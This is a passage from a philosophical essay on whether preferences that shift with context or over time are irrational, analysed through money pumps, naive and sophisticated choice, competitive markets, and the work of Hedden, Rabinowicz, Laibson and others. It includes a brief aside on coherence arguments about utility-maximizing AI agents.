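Filipović would rather give up transitivity as a universal requirement. This proposal treats an outcome as something a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are, such as a weekend at home. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, but they can still be rational, because the requirements of rationality vary with the kind of decision. Maurice might follow a rule that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, and take the first option that is good enough. If all three weekends are good enough, he takes the first one that comes up and doesn't keep switching between them. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms. The review found no evidence that anyone had fallen victim to a money pump.

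This proposal keeps transitivity from becoming empty, but we need to know where transitivity applies. To excuse Maurice and not Herb, we have to decide whose reasons are good enough, which was also the difficulty with Broome's justifiers. Filipović presents the proposal only as a brief draft and leaves this question for later work.

Even this restrictive view allows redescription in Ben's case. Filipović allows outcomes to differ in ways that don't depend on the rejected alternatives, so $100 from a theft is a different outcome from $100 as a gift. Tea at the office and tea at home are also different outcomes, because Ben can have either whatever else is on the menu. The dispute over redescription is mostly about people like Maurice, whose preferences depend on which alternatives are available.

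### A utility function for a twitching robot

The emptiness problem came up again in AI safety. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replied that we can view any agent as maximizing expected utility. Let h be everything that has happened so far, let a be an action, and let the agent's policy be the rule that determines what it does after each history. Then define

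U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot twitches left or right according to a fixed list of random numbers, and a function assigns 1 point to each twitch that matches the list and less to any other. After a hundred twitches the robot has scored 100, the highest score possible. Mr. S also maximizes a function of this kind when he pays the dean a third $20.

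Broome's trick distinguishes outcomes by the alternatives that were available, while Shah's construction distinguishes them by the whole history of the world. No history occurs twice, so no two choices can conflict. The LessWrong essay *a confusion about preference orderings* observes that rationality seems to require very little of preferences between completely specific histories, and that money pumps don't apply to them. A money pump has to return the agent to something it had before, but an agent that ranks whole histories can't be returned to one, because its history now includes the trades.

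Shah objects to using coherence to infer "this system pursues goals" from "this system is highly intelligent", but doesn't conclude that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has no content. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, whereas the construction assumes a world in which each action's result is certain. In such a world, the axioms require only that the agent's ranking be transitive, and we can always satisfy that by putting whatever it did at the top. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct but considers the issue more complex. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that behaviour we can rationalize from outside may still be incoherent given the agent's actual preferences.

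### When a utility function has content

We can measure how much a description rules out by counting patterns of choices. Suppose a man chooses between each pair of tea, coffee and water, once at the office and once at home. He makes six choices with two possible answers each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The table shows how many of them fit a single ranking without ties.

| What we include in the outcome | Patterns that fit, out of 64 |
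|---|---|
| The drink | 6 |
| The drink and the place | 36 |
| The drink, the place and the alternative | 64 |

Adding the place makes coherence easier to achieve but doesn't make it empty, because the man can still choose in a circle at the office or at home. Adding more places doesn't change this. With ten, only about 6% of the possible patterns of choice fit a ranking of drinks-in-places. If he can also choose between drinks in different places, as Ben can, two places are enough to give 15 pairs to compare, and only 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns fit. The requirement becomes empty once outcomes are divided so that no series of choices could lead back to the outcome it started from. For Herb's three choices, dividing Fiat was enough. Shah's construction goes further, because no outcome in it appears in more than one choice.

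One way to prevent this is to fix the description before we see the choices. A utility function written down in advance can turn out to be wrong. But we would still have to decide which one to write down, and for the robot's next hundred twitches we would have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good candidates. Rejecting every later description would also be too strict. We learned about Maurice's fear of cowardice only by asking him about choices that had puzzled us.

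We could also require the utility function to be simple. This would exclude the robot's, which is as long as the list of its twitches, but not Herb's, which has only four outcomes. How simple a function is also depends on which words we start with. Simplicity is a good guide for an observer choosing between explanations, but a poor requirement to impose on the agent, because having complicated tastes isn't irrational.

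Predicting new choices is a better test. If we learn Ben's four utilities from some of his choices, we can predict others, such as which drink he will order in advance and where he would rather spend the morning. We can't use the robot's function to predict its next twitch until we have seen it. A list of the random numbers would predict every twitch, but without using any values, so prediction isn't enough to show that something has preferences. We have evidence for the description of Ben because the same few values account for many different choices.

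Advance choices also show a problem with the function we wrote for Ann. Recall that R_w is the report when she decides at work, and H_h is the hike when she decides at home. Suppose she is at work and can settle Saturday now or wait until she gets home, where she knows she would choose the hike. She settles on the report, so U(R_w) > U(H_h). Another week, she is at home and can settle Saturday now or wait until she is at work, where she knows she would choose the report. She settles on the hike, so U(H_h) > U(R_w), and no function satisfies both inequalities.

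The woman who wants her decisions at home to favour her private life would pass this test. She has one ranking of R_w and H_h, so she would choose the same one in both places. Gustafsson's principle might still count against her, if rationality requires indifference to where one makes a decision. But if we ask only whether her preferences fit together, "U depends on context" is a finding about her, as it is about Ben. Both of them care about the context wherever they are, and this helps explain choices we didn't use to work out their utilities.

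In Ann's case, redescribing the outcomes doesn't capture anything she cares about. We could remove the contradiction by dividing her outcomes again, this time by where she was when she chose whether to settle the matter early, but she doesn't care about that either. If she later had a chance to undo her decision, we would have to divide them once more.

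## How a ranking that shifts with context can be exploited

Ann can now trade her Saturday booking. R is a desk reserved at the office, where she would finish the report, and H is a place on a guided hike. A broker deals in both, and Ann can reach the broker from work and from home. She always prefers more money to less, but $5 is too little to change her choice in either place. So at home she would rather pay $5 and have the hike than have the report, and at work she would rather pay $5 and have the report than have the hike.

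### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Ann starts with the desk. On Thursday evening, at home, she pays the broker $5 to swap it for the hike. On Friday, at work, she pays another $5 to swap back. She now has R − $10, but she could have had R by refusing both trades. She prefers R to R − $10 both at work and at home, because the two differ only in money. This is a *unanimous loss*, a result that ranks below an available alternative in every context.

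Each trade was good by the ranking Ann had when she made it, and neither ranking contains a cycle. Podgorski (2025) describes the same pattern with fruit in *Rationality and Time Bias*. Someone who prefers apples to oranges on Monday and oranges to apples on Tuesday will pay to swap an orange for an apple, then pay again the next day to swap back.

The broker can charge more than $5. Suppose Ann would pay up to $40 at work to have the report instead of the hike, and up to $30 at home to have the hike instead of the report. The broker can then charge her almost $70 for each pair of swaps. Each pair leaves her with the booking she started with, so the broker can repeat it until Saturday.

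Ben also pays for swaps in opposite directions, but each swap gets him the drink he wants in that place. Suppose someone gives him a coffee voucher for the office and a tea voucher for home, and he pays 50 cents to change each one. He spends a dollar and gets tea at the office and coffee at home, as he prefers. While at home, he would refuse to change tomorrow's office order from tea to coffee, even for free.

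### Paying to keep the booking

Ann can avoid the round trip by looking ahead. Suppose she realizes on Thursday evening that she will pay to swap back on Friday. If she buys the hike now, she will end up with R − $10. If she doesn't, she will still have the desk on Friday and will want to keep it. Even at home she prefers R to R − $10, so she refuses the trade.

But a broker who makes the last offer when Ann is at home can still profit from her. On Friday afternoon, Ann is at work and has the desk booked. The broker tells her that she will get one last offer that evening, to swap the desk for the hike for free. The broker also offers to lock her current booking for $5 so that nobody can change it. The table works backward from the evening.

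| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, at home: swap R for H at no charge | H | R | Accepts, because at home she prefers H to R |
| Afternoon, at work: pay $5 to lock R | R − $5 | H, because she would accept the evening offer | Pays, because at work she prefers R − $5 to H |

Ann ends up with R − $5, though she could have kept R by declining both offers. Both of her rankings place R above R − $5. At home, she ranks R − $5 last of the three results, so she would have been happier that evening if she had refused the lock.

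Like the Upfront Money Pump against Mr. S, this one relies on a correct prediction, but Ann has to predict in the afternoon what she will choose in the evening, when her ranking will be different. If she could count on herself to decline the free swap, she wouldn't need the lock.

The broker could charge almost $40 for the lock, but could sell it only once. The lock must also hold in the evening. If Ann could break it at home for $20, she would, because at home the hike is worth $30 more to her than the report. She would foresee this at work and pay nothing for the lock.

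In this story, the broker creates the temptation and then sells Ann protection from it. If free swaps were the hiking company's normal policy, the lock might look more like a useful service. Ann would still lose the same amount compared with declining both offers, but whether that loss shows she is irrational is a separate question.

### When two rankings don't conflict

Not every change of preference gives a broker this opportunity. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state the exact condition under which there is no conflict, which they take from a 1973 paper by Blackorby and others. A consumer divides her wealth among three periods and consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃. In the first period, her utility function U₁ ranks complete plans. In the second, c₁ is already settled, and U₂ ranks the remaining pairs (c₂, c₃). There is no conflict if and only if, for every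 value of c₁, some strictly increasing function T satisfies

U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃) = T(U₂(c₂, c₃ | c₁)).

The later ranking must put the options that are still open in the same order as the earlier one did. If it does, she will carry out her original plan whatever her wealth and the prices. Otherwise, she will abandon the plan at some combination of prices and wealth.

The condition allows later tastes to depend on what has happened. Someone who has a large lunch may want a small dinner without conflict, as long as they already thought at breakfast that a small dinner should follow a large lunch. Ben also satisfies the condition, because at home he already ranks tea above coffee for the office. Ann fails it with only two options. At home she assigns the hike a higher utility than the report, and no increasing function can reverse that order.

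Selden and Wei assume that the consumer faces no uncertainty. If people can also trade gambles, ranking outcomes in the same order in every context isn't enough to prevent exploitation. For example, the traveller who always ranks Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam in the same order may like gambling on them only at work. A broker could then charge this traveller to swap Bangkok for the gamble at work, and charge again to swap back at home. To prevent this, T must have the form au + b with a > 0.

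### Naive and sophisticated choice

In a paper from the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz began the study of what people do when their rankings conflict over time. Economists have since distinguished two ways of choosing. A *naive* chooser makes the best plan by their present ranking, takes the first step, and makes a new plan when their ranking changes. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what they would do after each possible first step, and takes the one that leads to the best result by their present ranking.

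If Ann is naive, she pays for the round trip, because on Thursday evening she expects to keep the hike. But she doesn't buy the lock, because on Friday afternoon she expects to keep the desk without it. That evening she swaps the desk for the hike for free. She then has the result she likes best at home, so she isn't worse off by all of her rankings. If she is sophisticated, she predicts her later choices, so she refuses the round trip but is caught by the other pump and pays for the lock.

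Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives a numerical example of how a trader can exploit a naive person. She consumes something on each of three days and always gives the current day twice the weight of any later day. Her utility functions on the first two days are

day one: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
day two: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day one she gives days two and three equal weight, but on day two she gives day two twice the weight of day three. A single trader makes her one offer each day, which she can only take or leave.

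| | Day one | Day two | Day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she has at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

On day one she accepts a smaller total in exchange for equal amounts on the last two days. On day two she gives up more to make those amounts unequal again. Each trade leaves her as well off as before by the ranking she has that day, and she would strictly prefer the trade if the offer were slightly better. But she ends up with less on all three days, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit.

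Laibson shows that the trader gains nothing from her if she is sophisticated, meaning she knows that on day two she will accept an offer that gives her twice as much on day two as on day three. Her original amounts, 2 and 1, already have this ratio, so the trader can't use a later change of mind to make her accept less. Ann was vulnerable to the lock because she started with a booking she would have given up at home.

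### One function that fits changing tastes

Conflicting rankings can sometimes lead to the same consumption as a single fixed one. Suppose the person in Laibson's example has 6 units in total and can move them between days at no cost. If she is naive, she plans on day one to consume 3, 1.5 and 1.5. She consumes the 3, but on day two she divides the rest into 2 and 1. If she is sophisticated, she expects this division and still finds it best to consume 3 on day one. Either way, she consumes 3, 2 and 1, as would someone who maximized this function throughout:

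ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

Selden and Wei give a general formula for such functions. They call a plan *effectively consistent* if naive and sophisticated choice always lead to the same consumption and one unchanging utility function would also produce that consumption. Her plan is effectively consistent in this example because logarithmic utility makes her spend half her wealth on day one, whatever the later prices are. The change in her tastes affects only how she divides the rest.

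Selden and Wei prove that the same thing happens for a wider class of preferences, in which first-period consumption doesn't depend on later prices, and for a second class, in which both functions add the utility of third-period consumption to the rest. Blackorby and others had stated that a single function can produce a sophisticated chooser's demands only if the rankings don't conflict, and these examples refute that claim. But if we replace the logarithm in the example with another standard power function, naive and sophisticated choice diverge and no fixed function fits. Selden and Wei leave open whether there are effectively consistent plans outside their two classes.

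A function that fits what this person consumes can still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and can again move units freely between days. If she consumes 2.5 on day one, she will exchange the remaining 2 and 1.5 on day two for about 2.33 and 1.17. On day one, she assigns these plans the following utilities:

- 1.47 to what she has at the start (2.5, 2, 1.5)
- 1.45 to consuming more today (3, 2, 1)
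- 1.42 to what will happen if she doesn't (2.5, 2.33, 1.17)

She can't rely on herself to keep what she started with, so she consumes 3 today and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her day-one ranking puts this below refusing every trade. So do her rankings on days two and three, since she has the same amount on day two and less on day three. This unanimous loss has the same cause as Ann's payment for the lock, though here nobody takes anything from her. The fixed function gives 3, 2 and 1 a higher utility than her starting amounts, so it correctly predicts her consumption but doesn't show the loss.

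Her consumption doesn't show whether she is naive or sophisticated, but the bonds she buys in advance would. Selden and Wei imagine that people buy bonds on day one to pay for consumption on the later days. With 6 units to spend, the naive person would buy bonds that pay 1.5 on each of the last two days, and would adjust her holdings on day two. The sophisticated person would buy bonds that pay 2 on day two and 1 on day three, and would keep them.

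### Time as a context

In these examples the context is the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to put money aside, prefers to buy one more small indulgence first. This person can end up with almost no savings even if no trader exploits them.

Podgorski explains when impatience causes such reversals. Suppose that on Monday someone values a pleasure at half its full worth if it comes on Tuesday, and at a third if it comes on Wednesday. Six units of pleasure on Tuesday are then worth 3 to her, and ten units on Wednesday are worth about 3.3, so she will pay a little to swap the six for the ten. If on Tuesday she again halves the value of a pleasure that comes the next day, the six units are worth 6 and the ten are worth 5, so she will pay to swap back.

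If she discounted by the same proportion for every day of delay, she would never change her mind about two pleasures with fixed dates. She would also avoid the reversal if she became more patient by Tuesday and cut the value of Wednesday's pleasure by only a third, making the ten units worth about 6.7. Traders can exploit her because her ranking changes between Monday and Tuesday, not simply because she is impatient. Podgorski's character Garfield has a stranger preference, since he dislikes pain on Mondays more than equal pain on other days, but traders can't exploit him in this way. Like Ben, he cares about when something happens, and his ranking is the same whatever day he considers it.

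Most people also prefer their pain to be over. Dougherty's *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011) shows that a trader can exploit this preference in people who also dislike risk, even though nobody can sell them the chance to move a pain into the past. In its example, a patient enters hospital on Monday and knows she is equally likely to receive either of two courses of painful surgery. The surgery causes amnesia, so on Wednesday she can't remember whether she had an operation the day before. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and both affect only how long she is in pain on Thursday.

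| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Painful surgery | 4 hours on Tuesday, 1 hour on Thursday | 3 hours on Thursday |
| Pain still to come, on Monday | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Pain still to come, on Wednesday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

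On Monday the early course is the worse outcome. The first pill makes it better and the late course worse, which narrows the gap between them from two hours to one. The pill also adds a minute to her expected pain, but Dougherty assumes that she dislikes risk enough to take it anyway. On Wednesday the late course is the worse outcome, because the long operation of the early course would already be over. The second pill narrows the gap between the two outcomes as she now sees them, without adding to her expected pain, so she takes that too. Whichever course she is on, she has one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills.

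Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't help her. On Monday, the first pill reduces the gap from two hours to one if she expects to refuse the second pill, and from three hours to two if she expects to take it. On Wednesday, she wants the second pill whether or not she took the first. So a patient will take both pills whether she is naive or sophisticated.

On Monday the patient most wants to take only the first pill, and on Wednesday she most wants to have taken only the second. On both days she would rather take neither than both. Dougherty points out that these are the preferences of the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, except that both players are the same patient on different days.

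### What exploitation requires

All of these pumps depend on four conditions, and removing any one of them protects Ann.

- Her contexts must disagree about the same thing. Ann's disagree about one Saturday. Ben's don't disagree, so he never pays to undo what he has just bought.
- There must be something that she values in every context and can lose. For Ann this is money, and for Dougherty's patient it is freedom from pain. If Ann didn't care about money at home, she would find R − $10 exactly as good as R there, so her loss wouldn't be unanimous.
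- What she does in one context must carry over to the next. If Ann couldn't change her booking again after Thursday evening, she would pay $5 and go on the hike, which is what she wanted at home. In Dougherty's case, both pills affect the same operation on Thursday.
- She must make her decisions one at a time, in different contexts. If Ann could decide about both the lock and the evening swap while she was at work, she would decline both and keep R for free. If she could decide about both at home, she would decline the lock and take the hike.

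Even when all four conditions hold, Ann loses money only if someone offers her suitable trades. Competition between traders affects which offers she gets.

### What competitive markets prevent

Laibson compares two people with mistaken beliefs about apples. One thinks eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one, but she can buy it at the ordinary price because many farms sell apples. The other thinks only apples from a particular farm will save her life. If the farmer knows this, her mistake can cost her a great deal.

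Laibson and Yariv's *Safety in Markets* (2007) proves that competition can also protect people whose preferences change over time. As Selden and Wei present the theorem, consumers know current and future prices, and those prices don't change between periods. Their preferences must be *time-separable*, which means that each utility function is a sum of separate terms for consumption in each period. They can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including false ones. Under these conditions, and standard assumptions about the shape of the utility functions, there is a competitive equilibrium in which no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

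The naive person who lost a third of a unit to a single trader would lose nothing if traders competed. On day one she could exchange 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, which has the same total, and on day two she could change her mind and trade back. Similarly, if several brokers competed for Ann's business, the price of a swap would fall towards the cost of arranging it. If that cost were zero, she could switch from the report to the hike and back for free.

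The theorem does not cover preferences that aren't time-separable. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, someone cares in the first period only about c₃, but in the second period maximizes

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where 0 < α < 1.

Here the value of consumption in the third period depends on what she has already consumed. If she has more to spend in the second period, she may leave less for the third. A sophisticated person who expects this can therefore do better, by her first-period ranking, if she gets rid of some of her wealth. For some prices and starting amounts, what she finally consumes is worth less than what she started with, even in a competitive market. Selden and Wei show that separability isn't always necessary to prevent this. If everyone's preferences belong to one of the two effectively consistent classes they describe, and prices are known and fixed, there is again an equilibrium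 in which nobody trades away their wealth. They warn that such people remain vulnerable to carefully chosen trades outside that equilibrium, and Laibson's single trader exploits this kind of person.

Trading costs weaken the protection too. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. The naive person who trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 and then back would pay the trading cost twice and end up with less than she started with. A sophisticated person would have no reason to make either trade. The protection also depends on an equilibrium, which may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences conflict over time, perfect foresight can be incompatible with prices that balance supply and demand.

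Laibson and Yariv's theorem also rules out only losses of wealth. The person who started with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 and ended with 3, 2 and 1 traded at competitive prices and kept all 6 units, but on every day she ranked the result below what she started with. Laibson notes that she could prevent this by buying a binding commitment on day one, if she were sophisticated enough to want one and no third party would help her undo it.

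Long-term contracts can sometimes protect naive consumers. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study firms that deal with consumers who overweight the present and don't realize they will do so again. The welfare loss from this bias shrinks toward zero as the contracts get longer, even if the firms have all the bargaining power or the consumers can't commit to staying. But the loss remains if firms don't know how strong the bias is, or if they can't stop consumers from signing contracts with other firms.

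## Whether being exploitable across contexts is irrational

When neither competition nor a suitable contract protects her, Ann may pay for a booking she could have kept for free. It is tempting to conclude that her preferences are irrational, by the following argument:

1. Preferences that shift between contexts can lead a fully informed agent to a unanimous loss.
2. Rational preferences never lead a fully informed agent to a unanimous loss.
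3. So preferences that shift between contexts are irrational.

Ann's payment for the lock supports the first premise, because she knew about both offers and correctly predicted her own choices. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a case that doesn't need a broker. A Russian nobleman, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. Today he can sign a contract that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he signed. If he makes both gifts, they cancel each other out.

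| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His ranking at 20 | left-wing gift only | no gifts | both gifts | right-wing gift only |
| His ranking at 60 | right-wing gift only | no gifts | both gifts | left-wing gift only |

At 20 he wants to sign no matter what he will do later, because the left-wing gift will either help his cause or cancel a gift to the right. At 60 he wants to give to the right for the same kind of reason. So he makes both gifts and keeps nothing, although at both ages he would rather have made neither. Foresight doesn't help him, just as it didn't help Dougherty's patient with her two pills. Hedden calls this kind of predictable loss over time *diachronic tragedy*.

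The first premise is therefore true, and the argument depends on the second.

### Losses without irrational preferences

Hedden discusses a puzzle in which sensible preferences lead to disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them all to someone, one at a time, within a minute. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to Hell, and anyone who eats finitely many goes to Heaven. This person wants above all to go to Heaven, but also wants to eat as much apple as possible. One more slice never turns a finite number of slices into an infinite one, so it always seems right to eat the next slice. But someone who eats every slice goes to Hell.

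We could limit the second premise to finite series of choices, since Ann makes only two. But Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, discusses a similar problem about beliefs that needs only three bets. Suppose a woman has taken an exam and is about to take a medicine that may make her too pessimistic. In the morning she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that, by evening, she will consider herself no more likely to have passed than failed. Even if that happens, she thinks now, the probability that she passed will be three quarters. The following bets are then fair by her own probabilities at the time of each:

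- In the morning she pays £1 for a bet that pays £5 if she becomes pessimistic.
- In the morning she also pays £15 for a bet that pays £20 if she passed. She gets her £15 back if she doesn't become pessimistic.
- In the evening, if she is pessimistic, she accepts £10 for a bet on which she must pay £20 if she passed.

If she doesn't become pessimistic, she loses £1 on the first bet. If she does, she gains £4 on that bet but loses £5 by buying a bet on the exam for £15 and selling it for £10. Either way, she is £1 worse off. If the bookmaker improves each bet for her by a few pence, she will accept them all even if she knows the whole plan. Refusing the morning bets wouldn't stop her from selling a bet on the exam in the evening.

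To avoid the loss, the woman could defer in the morning to whatever she expects to believe in the evening. A principle called Reflection requires this, but Rabinowicz thinks deferring is clearly unjustified when we have good reason to expect our judgement to get worse. Her morning beliefs are reasonable, and she shouldn't change them to match beliefs caused by a medicine. We can still fault her evening beliefs, but not the fact that they differ from her morning ones. To criticize Ann in a similar way, we would have to show that something is wrong with her ranking at work or at home, and the loss alone doesn't show that.

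### Rationality at a moment

Hedden argues that diachronic tragedy never shows, by itself, that someone's preferences are irrational. The case against the nobleman is that he can't do everything he ought to do, because he ought to sign at 20 and ought to give to the right at 60, but ought not to do both. Hedden rejects the claim that he ought not to do both, because "ought" applies only to a person's options, and signing at 20 and then giving to the right at 60 is not an option for anyone at any time.

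This reply relies on Hedden's account of options, which imposes three conditions. An option must be something the person is able to do. The person must also believe that they can do it and that doing it is completely under their control. Finally, a person's options must depend only on their present beliefs and desires.

Hedden illustrates the conditions with a hiker at a swollen creek. She could wade across, but she doubts it, so it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. A second hiker has the same beliefs and desires but isn't strong enough to cross. If the first hiker were rationally required to cross and the second to go home, people in the same state of mind would face different requirements. So crossing isn't an option for either hiker, though both can *decide* to cross. Hedden concludes that our options at any moment are just the decisions we can make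 at that moment.

Whether the nobleman makes a mistake then depends on what he believes about his future self. If he correctly believes he will stick to whatever he decides at 20, he should decide to sign and never give to the right. Leaving the later gift open would be irrational. But he may make this decision, expect to stick to it, and then change his mind at 60. Or he may believe at 20 that nothing he decides will affect what he does at 60. In both cases he can end up making both gifts even though each decision was rational when he made it.

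One objection is that people can be wrong even about which decisions they can make. Someone may feel sure that they can decide to jump from a high diving board and discover at the edge that they can't. If so, decisions don't always meet Hedden's conditions either, and we have less reason to exclude ordinary actions from a person's options. But Hedden's verdict on Ann doesn't depend on excluding them, because refusing the evening swap isn't an action she can perform in the afternoon.

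Other critics think rationality must cover longer periods. A review of Hedden's later book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of earning a degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stay committed to it. Andreou discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who always plans to save for retirement but keeps buying one more small indulgence might be an example, because they fail at a goal they had all along. Ann has no constant goal for her Saturday, but she wants to keep her money whether she is at work or at home. Tenenbaum's view might therefore let us criticize her for wasting $5, but it wouldn't follow that she should have only one ranking.

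*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one requirement that applies over time, namely to fill in the details of our partial plans. This may be right, but Ann could plan her Friday in full detail at work and still not want to carry out the plan once she got home.

Hedden thinks that some preferences are irrational, and he suggests an argument against cyclic preferences that doesn't mention exploitation. There can't be more reason to want A than B, more reason to want B than C, and more reason to want C than A, so someone with a cycle must have at least one preference that reasons don't support. We could try the same argument on Ann. There can't be more reason to want the report than the hike and also more reason to want the hike than the report. But this works only if the strength of her reasons doesn't depend on which ranking she has. A Humean would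 say that it does. Someone who thinks that it doesn't might still think that the reasons for the report and the hike are too evenly balanced, or too different, to settle which she should prefer.

### Why a change of mind can look foolish

People who accept Hedden's view may still feel that it is foolish to pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, explains this feeling without assuming that it is correct. In one example, a game show contestant knows that one box contains a beach holiday and another a skiing holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in either box and then chooses which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach and expects to keep preferring it, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

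On another show, a contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise but doesn't know which box contains which. She puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing the ranch holiday. It turns out to contain the cruise, so she takes the other box. Both contestants could have had their preferred holiday and the $50, but only the first seems irrational.

Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her loss. If she had taken the beach holiday, nobody would have known she had changed her mind. The second contestant has clearly lost a bet whichever box she takes. People need others to see them as reliable partners, and Doody thinks this has led us to care, for its own sake, about having a flattering and plausible story to tell about ourselves. If the first contestant has this desire, and nothing outweighs it, taking the skiing holiday is a mistake at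 the moment she does it. We don't need a requirement that applies over time to explain what she did wrong.

If this explanation is correct, our feeling that such behaviour is irrational is weak evidence for the second premise, though Doody doesn't try to prove that Hedden is right. The explanation also suggests that we should judge Ann less harshly than the first contestant. Doody notes that predictable changes of preference needn't make someone hard to cooperate with, and anyone who knows Ann can predict hers.

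### Blaming the structure of the preferences

Gustafsson blames the cycle in Mr. S's preferences, not his payment to the corrupt dean. So we wouldn't answer Gustafsson by defending Mr. S the way Hedden defends the nobleman, on the grounds that he can't make his later self refuse the dean's offers.

Ann can't secure the desk for free either, but that's because her ranking at home differs from her ranking at work. Suppose a colleague who prefers the hike will decide about the evening swap instead of Ann. At work, Ann would still pay $5 for the lock, and we wouldn't call either person's preferences irrational. Mr. S would still have a cycle even if other people made his later choices. Examining him at a single moment is enough to find that fault, but it reveals no fault in Ann.

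Two of Gustafsson's principles make it hard to extend this criticism to Ann. The first forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. It doesn't mention constant preferences, so Ann seems to violate it. The second says that an irrational series of choices, made by someone whose beliefs and preferences aren't irrational, must include at least one irrational choice. Gustafsson defends the second principle by arguing that someone who violates no requirement at any moment in a period doesn't seem to violate one during the period. He adds that a requirement on the series alone couldn't guide anyone, because we always choose at a particular time.

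This defence also supports Ann. Her ranking is coherent in each place. At work, buying the lock is the best she can do given what she expects, and once the lock is in place she has nothing left to decide at home. We could condemn her only by saying that it is irrational for her ranking to change, but Gustafsson accepts that people may revise their preferences. It therefore seems best to apply the rule against paying for what one could have kept only to agents whose ranking stays fixed, as it does in all of Gustafsson's pumps.

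### Deciding one issue at a time

Rabinowicz agrees that money pumps don't show that any preferences are irrational in themselves, but thinks we can still draw useful advice from them. Schemes that combine several offers work only on people who decide about each offer separately, whom Rabinowicz calls *disunified*.

The offers can also come all at once. Suppose two horses are in the same race and can't both win. Someone gives each a probability of 0.4, but gives only 0.6 to the claim that one of them will win. By these probabilities, £4 is a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if a particular one of the horses wins, and £6 is a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if either does. Suppose this person buys a bet on each horse for £8 in total and sells the bet on either horse for £6. If one of the horses wins, they collect £10 and pay out £10. If neither wins, they collect and pay out nothing.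 They lose £2 in both cases. Anyone who wanted more money and worked out the combined result of the three bets would not accept them all. The same is true of Mr. S's trades and the bets about the exam.

A pump therefore supports only a conditional recommendation, to satisfy the requirement if you are going to make your decisions separately. We often have to decide separately, because deciding everything at once is complicated and our self-control may not last long enough to carry out the decision. For Ann, the advice would be to bring her two rankings into line if she will keep making some decisions at work and others at home. Whether she should follow it depends on how much she would lose by changing a ranking and how often she meets brokers.

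Ann could also avoid the loss by deciding about everything at once, but her Saturday would then follow the preferences she has in the context where she decides, at the expense of those she has in the other.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that pumps spread over time don't show even this much. According to Rabinowicz, Levi argued in 2002 that people at the start of a pump can predict their later choices but not control them. They can't choose to refuse every offer, so they don't choose anything worse than an available option. Their loss is only a kind of tax on their preferences. Changing their preferences to avoid the tax would be like deciding that grapes they can't reach are sour, and rationality doesn't require it.

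Rabinowicz replied by changing the example. Suppose that people could decide on the whole series of offers at the start, and would carry out their decision, but instead consider each offer as it comes. They could then refuse everything, just as they could if all the offers came at once. Levi answered in 2006 that the mistake in this case is to ignore available options, whatever the person's preferences are. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because nobody considers every available option. He thinks it is enough that, when people consider an option and something available is sure to be better, they also consider at least one such alternative. Someone who thinks only about whether to accept the next offer can satisfy this weaker rule, because refusing every offer isn't certain to be better than accepting that one.

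This defence doesn't seem to work for the lock, because buying it is certain to leave Ann worse off than declining both offers. If she can settle both choices at work, Rabinowicz's own rule requires her to consider doing so, and buying the lock is a mistake. If she can't, she is in the position Levi first described and is only paying a tax. Neither case gives us a reason to call her rankings irrational.

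Levi also objected to cyclic preferences, as Davidson and colleagues had, because such preferences can rule out a rational choice from the full list. Rabinowicz doubts that they always do. Ann doesn't have the problem anyway, since she has a clear favourite in both places.

### Keeping to a compromise

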